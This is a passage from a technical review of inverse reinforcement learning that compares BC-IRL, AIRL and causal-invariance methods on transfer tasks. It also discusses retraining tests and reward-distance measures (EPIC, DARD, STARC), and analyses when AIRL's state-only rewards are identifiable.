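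In practice, Szot and colleagues take one policy step per reward update, continuing from the previous policy. The method needs a learning algorithm whose update is a differentiable function of the reward, which rules out some popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC). *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states IRL in the same two-level form and notes that the problem may also need a rule for choosing among policies when several are optimal for the same reward.

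### Four demonstrations and new starting points

In the simplest test, a point on a plane has five steps to reach a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations start from the corners and together form an X. After learning a reward, the researchers froze it and trained a new policy on it for five million steps, first from the same starting points and then from a non-overlapping set.

They compared BC-IRL with four maximum-entropy methods. One computes Z exactly by dividing the plane into cells. Guided cost learning estimates Z from samples, and f-IRL matches the states the agent visits to those the expert visits. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and takes its reward from that network. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, so 0.04 means a distance of about 0.2.

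| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | Fresh policy, same starts | Fresh policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

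BC-IRL's reward is highest at the goal and falls with distance in every direction. The other methods' rewards are high along the X and uniformly low between its arms, where the new policies start.

Szot and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard errors over three runs, but the standard error of three non-negative numbers can't be larger than their mean, as it would be in AIRL's 0.53 ± 0.78. The figures are probably standard deviations. AIRL's result would then fit two runs that ended at about 0.08, as in training, and a third that ended at about 1.43. The evidence against AIRL and exact maximum entropy is therefore weaker than it looks from the averages, but f-IRL and guided cost learning failed more consistently.

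The policy that guided cost learning trained alongside its reward had the best score of all, but the finished reward could not train a new policy, even from the same starting points. The original policy had learned from a long series of changing rewards, and presumably the last one was not enough by itself.

### Hard to learn from, or wrong

An X-shaped reward is still highest near the centre, because all four demonstrations end there. Szot and colleagues therefore trained a policy on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps, three times as long as before. The policy got within 0.08 ± 0.01 of the goal, the same as in training. A policy trained on BC-IRL's reward got within 0.04 in fewer than five million steps. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to where each reward peaks, which is 0.04 from the centre for AIRL and 0.02 for BC-IRL.

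AIRL's reward did fairly well here as measured by regret, which assumes the agent follows the best policy for the learned reward. In the shorter test, the agent failed to find that policy because a nearly flat reward gives little indication of which way to go. More computing time can fix a slow search, but it cannot fix a reward with the wrong optimum. Longer training would not necessarily have helped if the demonstrations had ended in different places or the goal had moved.

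In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested the difficulty of learning more directly. Potential shaping doesn't change the maximum-entropy objective, so optimising that objective doesn't favour rewards that are easy to learn from. They therefore added a shaping term to the reward after learning it, and searched for a term that makes learning fast. In each of 300 rounds, they trained a policy with each of 64 random variations of the term, for only the early part of a full training run, then moved the term towards the variations that earned the most learned reward during that training.

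Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so any benefit must come from easier learning. On simulated robots, the shaping term made training faster and improved the final result when 5 per cent of the agent's actions were random. It also helped when limb lengths changed. But the search trains thousands of policies, so it saves effort only if there is a simulator that takes little compute to run.

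BC-IRL's advantage was smaller when the researchers put an obstacle in front of the goal. The task now lasted 50 steps, and the 100 demonstrations all started in the top right-hand corner. From new starts, BC-IRL's squared distance was 0.79 ± 0.65, lower than AIRL's 1.42 ± 0.18 but hardly better than exact maximum entropy's 0.83 ± 0.01. Even from starts in that corner, a fresh policy trained on BC-IRL's reward had a squared distance of 0.62, compared with 0.08 for the policy trained alongside the reward. Policies trained on a hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than those trained on BC-IRL's reward, but training on a reward given only at the goal failed.

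### A robot arm reaching for distant goals

Szot and colleagues then used a simulated Fetch robot, whose seven-joint arm has 20 time steps to bring its tip within 10 centimetres of a target that changes every episode. The targets in the 100 demonstrations were inside a 20-centimetre cube, and the tests used larger cubes. The reward is the same kind of network as before, but it now has to score many states unlike those it was trained on.

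On the training targets, policies trained from scratch succeeded 100 per cent of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 96 per cent with AIRL's. The next table gives success rates on the larger cubes. The "reward" columns are for new policies trained on those cubes, and the "policy" columns are for the original policies used there without further training.

| Side of cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL policy |
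|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 40 cm | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 55 cm | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The training cube fills only about 5 per cent of the largest test cube. Leaving it out made almost no difference, with success rates of 78 per cent for BC-IRL's reward and 34 per cent for AIRL's. (The appendix gives AIRL 38 per cent instead of 34 in the main test.)

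Training a new policy on the transferred reward usually worked better than transferring the old policy, but the comparison is uneven because only the new policies were trained in the new setting, for a million steps. On the largest cube, AIRL's reward was so uninformative that a new policy trained on it did no better than AIRL's old policy.

The researchers also transferred the policy and reward together, training the old policy further on the old reward. For BC-IRL, this worked about as well as training a new policy from scratch. For AIRL, it sometimes made the policy much worse. On targets inside the 25-centimetre cube but outside the training cube, AIRL's old policy succeeded 74 per cent of the time without further training and only 5 per cent after it, although a new policy trained on the same reward succeeded almost every time. Szot and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the old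 policy explored too little to find the new targets and drifted towards states that resembled the demonstrations.

More demonstrations did not help AIRL. On the largest cube, its reward gave a success rate of 42 per cent with five demonstrations and 38 per cent with 100, while BC-IRL's gave 69 and 76. But the extra demonstrations came from the same small cube, so they contained little about distant targets. The researchers report the longer training run only for the point, not the arm, so it is unclear whether AIRL's reward for the arm was also slow to learn from or simply wrong.

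BC-IRL is also sensitive to the policy's learning rate. When the rate was 0.01 or 0.1, success on the training targets fell to between 2 and 64 per cent.

In a third task, three robotic fingers had to reach separate targets after a single demonstration. BC-IRL's squared distance to the targets rose from 0.002 in training to about 0.006 from new starting positions, and AIRL's rose from 0.007 to about 0.012. The two increases were similar, so most of BC-IRL's lead from the new positions was already present in training.

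### Mixed demonstrations and causal invariance

A reward can also follow the expert's path too closely because the demonstrations come from several experts with different habits. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) address this by adding a penalty to the maximum-entropy objective. They assume that all the experts pursue the same goal and differ only incidentally, so a good reward should explain each expert's demonstrations separately, not just the pooled data.

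Let the reward be a weighted sum of features φ that a neural network computes. For each expert i, the learner minimises

−log-likelihoodᵢ + λ‖Eᵢ[φ] − E_model[φ]‖²,

summed over the experts. The penalty is the squared gap between an expert's average features and the model's, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose three commuters travel to the same office. The first supplies 40 trips, all by the river, the second supplies 10 through the park, and the third supplies one over the hill. River trips make up 78 per cent of the pooled data, so an ordinary fit rewards the river until the model goes that way 78 per cent of the time, which no actual commuter does. For a feature that marks river trips, the model's average differs from the first commuter's by 0.22 and from each of the others' by 0.78, and the squares of these gaps add up to about 1.28. No single model can match all three commuters on this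 feature, so the penalty on the squared gaps disappears only if the network stops distinguishing the routes. The network can keep features that all the trips share, such as arriving at the office.

Ovinnikov and colleagues ran a grid-world version of this with three groups of experts on different routes. The groups had 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to a caption. Without the invariance penalty, the reward overfitted the demonstrated paths, and an ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent this. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all the routes. In a second grid, five groups crossed from left to right by different paths, and only the invariance penalty recovered a reward that increased to the right. The researchers judged both results by looking at maps of the reward.

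They then measured transfer on five simulated robots, using ten demonstrations for each. To vary the demonstrations, they added random noise to a trained policy's actions with 30 per cent probability at each step. They learned rewards, froze them, and used them to train new policies for a million steps in simulators with altered body mass, joint range, motor range or friction. The table shows the true reward earned with altered body mass when AIRL was the underlying method. The smoothness penalty limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs.

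| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

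The invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of 60 comparisons, which covered three underlying methods, four kinds of change and five robots. But many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty alone gave most of the improvement, which suggests that much of the problem came from a jagged reward rather than from confusing experts' habits with their goals. The invariance penalty made little difference during reward learning, and its benefit appeared only when new policies were trained on the finished reward.

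The best λ varied between robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 and reported the best ones for each robot. Someone without the true reward could not choose λ in the same way. Ovinnikov and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of an automatic method for setting λ.

The penalty also needs experts who differ enough. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves, for ordinary prediction tasks, that a penalty of this kind can fail to rule out misleading features when the training settings are very similar. Experts that are noisy copies of one policy may well be too similar. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the invariance principle to rewards for language models, aiming to stop features such as an answer's length from affecting the score. Those rewards are learned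 from people's preferences between answers rather than from demonstrations.

### A few expert states from the new setting

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) transfers rewards to combinations of dynamics and goals that no expert has demonstrated together. It trains one network to represent what demonstrations under the same dynamics have in common, and another to represent what demonstrations with the same goal have in common. A state's reward is its similarity, in both representations, to the expert's states at the same stage of the task. The method rewards resemblance to the expert by design, but the dynamics and the goal can come from different sets of demonstrations.

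The method also uses some expert states from the new combination. On HalfCheetah, with 20 per cent of the states from one expert trajectory, the resulting policies earned 95 per cent of the expert's true reward. This fell to 53 per cent with 10 per cent of the states, 27 per cent with 5 per cent, and 4 per cent with none. Three competing methods earned 3 to 6 per cent without any such states. Gui and colleagues place transfer without such states outside the scope of their work.

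## Training a fresh policy on the finished reward, and other ways to test it

In the reaching task, guided cost learning's finished reward could not be used to train a new policy, although the policy trained alongside it did best. Many IRL methods train a policy and a reward together, and papers often report only how much true reward that policy earns, which is a fair score for the policy but weak evidence about the learned reward.

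A policy trained alongside the reward can succeed where a new policy trained on the finished reward fails, because the first policy keeps what it learned from earlier versions of the reward. Suppose that in an early round the reward rises towards a door, and a robot learns to walk there as the expert does. The robot then stops visiting the far side of the room, so training gets no new data from there to correct the reward. Because the reward network uses the same weights for all states, small updates near the door can distort its output on the far side. The old policy still walks to the door, but a new policy starts by moving at random and has to learn from the distorted part.

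### Samplers and relearners

In the *retraining test*, the researcher freezes the finished reward, trains a new policy on it from random initial settings, and scores that policy by the true objective. This removes the old policy's advantage. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied when learned rewards fail this test. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the *sampler* and the new policy the *relearner*.

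Their rewards came from preferences, not from demonstrations. The sampler acts, and a labeller compares pairs of short segments of its behaviour. In these experiments the labeller was a program that knew the true reward and preferred segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the segments' total true rewards. This is the maximum-entropy formula for a world with only two possible trajectories. A network learns a reward that makes the labels probable, the sampler trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats.

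The same problem can arise with demonstrations, because the network still learns from the states in its data, and more and more of those come from a policy that already behaves well. Demonstrations may make the problem worse, because a good expert shows no failures, whereas a labeller can say which of two failures is less bad.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) used AIRL to learn a state-only reward in a simulated maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. The policy trained alongside the learned reward earned a true reward of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the frozen learned reward in the same maze earned an average true reward of −27.3.

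### A better sampler and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

More practice improved the sampler's score but lowered the scores of new policies trained on the finished reward. A researcher who chose the amount of practice by the sampler's score would therefore have picked the worst reward for training a new policy.

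The likely reason is that the compared segments mostly showed good running with 8 million steps, but covered the whole range from bad to good with 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-practised sampler left the network with too few examples of the stage between flailing and running, which a new policy has to get through first. If so, keeping more of the sampler's clumsy early attempts in the comparisons should help.

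The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world, where relearners did slightly better than their samplers and extra training did not clearly harm them. The researchers suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy for its reward or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

### Spurious peaks in unvisited states

The design of the reward model matters too. In another of McKinney and colleagues' worlds, a wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inner room. In this world they computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, so slow learning cannot explain the failures.

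When the reward was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Every relearner at least matched its sampler when the reward was the average of five networks. The samplers performed about equally well with either reward, so someone who looked only at their scores would have had no reason to prefer five networks to one.

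The samplers rarely left the inner room, so the data hardly constrained the reward in the outer one. A network can accidentally give some of the outer room's cells very high values, and the best policy for the learned reward then goes to those cells and stays there.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the inner room is worth 10 per step, the outer room has 200 cells, and a network's output in each cell is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. A given cell has about a 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding 10, but the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 71 per cent. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 4/√5, or about 1.8, and the chance that any cell exceeds 10 falls to about two in a million. Real networks trained on overlapping data make partly the same errors, so averaging them helps less.

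The tasks and their true rewards were simple, and McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not solve the problem at a larger scale.

### Repaired rewards and longer training

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, applied the retraining test to hand-written rewards that an algorithm had corrected. Their method adds a learned correction to the hand-written reward. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and adjusts the correction to fit those preferences. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse one over raising that of the better one.

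The researchers retrained policies on the repaired rewards for three simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. After the usual amount of training, the new policies were near-optimal in all three. With further training, performance held up in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually got worse in the insulin task.

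They recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies trained during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the insulin reward is safe only with a limit on training time. Longer training should bring a policy closer to the best one for the learned reward, so the insulin reward probably has more regret than a test of the usual length suggests.

Training for longer than usual can thus help to show whether a reward is slow to learn from, like AIRL's in the reaching task, or has the wrong optimum. The policy should get better at the task if the reward is only slow to learn from, and worse if the optimum is wrong. Learning algorithms can also become unstable even with a correct reward, so an equally long run on the true reward would be a useful control.

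### What the same environment cannot show

A reward can pass the retraining test in the environment where it was learned and still be wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there under either ranking. If A becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

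Retraining in altered environments can also expose such errors, and so can comparing the learned reward with the true one without training a policy.

### Changing one thing at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) provides a systematic set of altered environments. A robot with a gripper moves among coloured blocks in a flat, square workspace. The eight tasks include pushing a block to the opposite corner, arranging the blocks in a line and sorting them by colour. People demonstrate each task from a single starting arrangement, and a program scores every attempt from 0 to 1.

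Each task has up to seven test versions. One shifts everything slightly, and another completely rearranges the workspace. Others change the blocks' colours, shapes or number, or the friction and motor strength. The last version combines all the changes that apply. Episodes are equally long in all versions of a task, so their length cannot reveal the goal.

The table shows average scores over all tasks, with ten demonstrations per task.

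| Method | As demonstrated | Slight shifts | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Changing the layout hurt performance most. In one task the robot drove through much the same arc wherever it started. New colours often made it freeze or move the wrong way, even in tasks where colour was irrelevant. Training on several tasks together, which the researchers had hoped would help, often made no difference or made performance worse, perhaps because the policy used colour to tell the tasks apart. A single average over all the changes would have hidden the difference between the effects of colour and shape.

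However, these scores are for policies that Toyer and colleagues moved to the new versions without retraining. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), who choose training environments by worst-case regret, cite the work in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as evidence that IRL methods overfit to the dynamics. The results don't quite support that, because they concern imitation policies and the failures that Toyer and colleagues emphasise came from changes to the objects. To test a reward on MAGICAL, a researcher would freeze it and train a new policy in each version.

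Even then, retraining reveals only the errors that show up in the chosen variations. It also takes a lot of compute, and a poor score may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure for comparing rewards without a policy. It treats two rewards as equal if they differ only by potential shaping or a positive scale factor, since neither changes the best policy.

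**Remove the shaping.** EPIC replaces each reward R by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s, it has lowered the average reward from s by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

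For example, take a world with two states, G and N, and γ = 0.9, and ignore the actions. The true reward is 1 for every step that starts in G. Shaping with Φ(G) = 1 and Φ(N) = 0 turns this into a reward of 0.9 for every step that ends in G.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Either one after removing the shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| G to G | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| G to N | 1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| N to G | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
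| N to N | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |

EPIC then removes the scale by dividing each adjusted reward by its typical size. A reward ten times as large as the original would have ±4.5 in the last column, but the division gives both rewards the same values.

**Measure the distance.** What remains is the typical difference between the two rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. It works out as

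distance = √[(1 − ρ)/2],

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

None of these steps uses the dynamics, so EPIC can detect the fault in the earlier example before anyone swaps the actions. If the coverage distribution includes every transition, even those in which action a leads to N, the reward stored per action is a positive distance from the true reward.

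Gleave and colleagues also prove that the regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward and K limits how much more often the two best policies make any transition than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound holds under any dynamics for which K is large enough, but it is very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1 in size, no policy can earn more than 100, so with ‖R‖₂ = 1 the bound tells us something only when the distance is below about 0.0000016.

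### The choice of transitions

In practice, then, the case for EPIC depends on experiments. The next table gives distances from the true reward in the maze under three coverage distributions, and the true reward that fresh policies earned. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make EPIC fail. It equals the true reward except at a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

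| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
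| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with a small distance in the original maze yielded good policies in both mazes. Mirage looked nearly perfect when tested on random moves or on the expert's moves, because neither often reaches the spot behind the wall. The mixture of the two revealed the fault, because the expert's moves get round the wall and the random moves then stray from the goal. The fault was easy to detect only because Mirage's designers knew where it was.

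A large EPIC distance doesn't always mean a bad policy either. In McKinney and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, the distances began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did not get clearly worse. The reward's errors may have been in places that didn't affect the best policy for that grid.

### Impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws s and s′ independently, it evaluates the reward on steps that cannot happen, such as a household robot jumping across a room. A reward written by hand gives sensible values for such steps, but a network that was not trained on them may output anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws the next states from a model of the environment.

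In a test on a simulated robot arm, policies trained on one learned reward earned 82.3, about the same as with the true reward, while those trained on another earned 32.8. With transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the worse reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one.

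In exchange, DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same, so it is less suited to predicting what happens when they change. It is also sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, for example when a robot moves in tiny steps and the reward is its distance from a goal.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that both measures miss one kind of equivalence. On the slippery grid described earlier, two rewards were interchangeable because they agreed on average over the places where the agent might slip. Under EPIC, they count as different. Under STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), they correctly count as equivalent on the slippery grid and different on a dry one.

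One version of STARC replaces the reward by

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics and V is the long-run value of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. This measures how much better it is to take action a once and then act at random than to act at random throughout. Dividing by size and measuring the difference then work much as in EPIC.

The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that worst-case regret, divided by the range of returns possible in that environment, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound on regret scales with the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the policies'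 returns hardly differ.

In small random environments, across 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Estimates are less reliable in continuous worlds. On a simulated arm, the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. STARC still ranked the copy closer to the true reward than a reward with a second, false target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) and the true reward's negative (1.71). *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards from a limited sample of transitions.

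One can test a reward for a new environment by computing STARC with the new dynamics. This requires at least a simulator of that environment, and the result applies only there. EPIC can cover environments that nobody has specified yet, but only by relying on the network's outputs for transitions it wasn't trained on.

### When nobody knows the true reward

All these tests score something against the true reward, which nobody can write down for a real person. Part of the retraining test still works without it. If people have watched the sampler and are satisfied with its behaviour, they can check whether a fresh policy trained on the finished reward behaves the same way. A large difference suggests a problem with the reward.

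Gleave and colleagues suggest two uses for distances between rewards. The makers of a benchmark could learn a stand-in reward from a very large set of human data and compare other rewards with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, any reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward. However, it is difficult to establish how close the stand-in is to the true reward. Researchers could also learn rewards by several methods and look for clusters, on the grounds that a result many methods reach is more likely to be right. But methods that share data can make the same mistakes. If every toll in the commuter's town is on a bridge, ten algorithms might all wrongly divide the penalty evenly between tolls and bridges.

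The remaining option is to watch the person in a new environment. An observer can learn the commuter's reward in one town, use it to predict her routes in another, and compare the predictions with a few trips she makes there.

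## A shifted maze and a disabled robot: rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that assigns numbers only to states cannot store a bonus for a particular action, so it avoids the fault in the swapped-actions example. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built AIRL around this restriction. They tested it by moving a wall in a maze and disabling two legs of a simulated robot, and only AIRL with a state-only reward produced a reward that still worked. Other researchers, including Gleave and colleagues in their maze, have often had much worse results with AIRL.

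### A discriminator that contains the policy

AIRL alternates between training a policy and training a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the policy. In its basic form the discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the known probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the function to be learned. (GRACE later used the same formula to score its programs.) The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term favours actions that the policy seldom takes and is the same bonus for randomness as in the maximum-causal-entropy model.

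In the two-action world from earlier, the expert takes action a 71 per cent of the time. Suppose the policy still chooses evenly between a and b. The best discriminator then puts the probability that an observed action a came from the expert at 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.5), or 59 per cent. This requires exp(f) = 0.71 for a. The policy's reward is log(0.71/0.5) = 0.35 for a and −0.55 for b, so the policy starts to take a more often. Once it matches the expert, both rewards are zero and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

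At that point f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, −0.34 for action a and −1.24 for action b. This is the reward that only restates the policy. Under the maximum-entropy model, f is also the expert's *advantage*, the long-run value of taking an action minus the value of being in the state.

### Splitting the advantage

Fu and colleagues' remedy was to give f a fixed structure:

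f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, the learner keeps g as the reward and discards the potential h. In a deterministic world with a true reward r that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the long-run value of a state. Setting g = r and h = V therefore reproduces the expert exactly.

In the two-action world, V is 1 in G, 0 in N and log(e^0.9 + 1) = 1.24 in s₀. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.24 = −0.34 for action a and 0 + 0 − 1.24 = −1.24 for action b, the same values as before. The preference for action a now comes from h, while g is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, so an agent that plans with g after the swap takes action b and reaches G.

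### Linked states

The split helps only if no other g would fit as well. Fu and colleagues' condition for this concerns which states are *linked*. Two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃.

Their main theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that every state in the training environment is linked to every other. Under these assumptions, a learned state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in the training environment equals the true reward plus a constant, so it produces the right policy under any dynamics.

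The proof starts from the fact that two state-only rewards with the same policy can differ only by γE[f(s′)] − f(s), for some function f of the state (not the discriminator's f). Neither reward depends on the action, so their difference must be the same for every action. In a deterministic world, this means that all the states that could follow s have the same f. Because links connect all the states, f is constant everywhere, and so is the difference between the rewards.

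Fu and colleagues also give a converse theorem, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is true for rewards stored per state and action. If every action has the same effect, all actions are equally good under a state-only true reward, so any preference between them in the learned reward is a mistake. However, Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state too, and it is false for those. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policy. It does so under all dynamics if the shaped reward keeps its dependence on the next state, so a state-only reward is one of several safe choices.

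### A chequerboard where every move changes colour

Some states may not be linked even in an ordinary environment. Suppose an agent on a chequerboard must move one square up, down, left or right at each step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour. All the white squares are linked to one another, and so are all the black ones, but no white square is linked to a black one.

With γ = 0.9, we can therefore add −1 to the reward of every black square and +0.9 to the reward of every white square without changing any policy. Along a path that starts on white, the additions are 0.9, then 0.9 × (−1), then 0.81 × 0.9, then 0.729 × (−1), and each consecutive pair cancels. Along a path that starts on black, the additions sum to −1 whatever route it takes. The altered reward still depends only on the state, and no number of demonstrations on this board can rule it out.

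Now suppose the agent can stay where it is. The goal is a black square worth 1 for every step the agent spends there, and all other squares are worth 0. The agent starts on a white square next to the goal.

| Plan | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step on and off the goal for ever | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Step onto the goal and stay there (new) | 9 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the white square (new) | 0 | 9 |

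The rewards agree on the only plan in the table that was possible on the old board, but an agent with the altered reward now waits on white and loses all of the 9 available. Additions just over half as large would have the same effect. If the expert had been able to stand still during the demonstrations, the squares of both colours would have been linked, and seeing the expert stop on the goal would have ruled out the altered reward.

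### What randomness does to the guarantee

The main theorem is stated without assuming deterministic dynamics, but the step from equal averages to equal values of f needs them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a counterexample with three states in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). From the middle state, the agent moves left, moves right or stays where it is, each with probability 1/3. Once it reaches the left or right state, it never leaves. All three states are linked, but f need not be constant.

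Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the linking condition with another:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In plain terms, the condition holds when the expert eventually settles into the same part of the world wherever it starts. In the three-state example it can end up on the left or on the right, so the condition fails.

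But P averages over the expert's actions, which hides the information that matters. The three-state matrix could describe a world where every action in the middle state has the same random result, so the expert's choices there tell us nothing about the reward. It could also describe a world with three reliable actions, one leading to each state, and an expert who chooses evenly among them. The three states must then be equally valuable, which fixes a state-only reward up to a constant. The rank condition fails in both worlds, so it isn't necessary. The chequerboard shows that it isn't sufficient. If the expert sometimes makes every possible move, it can reach the whole board from any start and the condition holds, but the reward is still undetermined. To identify a state-only reward up to a constant, constant functions must be the only functions f whose expected next value in each state is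 the same for every action.

This weakens another result by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), who ask in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how often the rank condition holds when the transition matrix P is unknown. They draw each row of P uniformly from all probability distributions over the states, and use random matrix theory to study P − I as the number of states grows. One singular value of P − I is exactly 0 and all the others are close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this.

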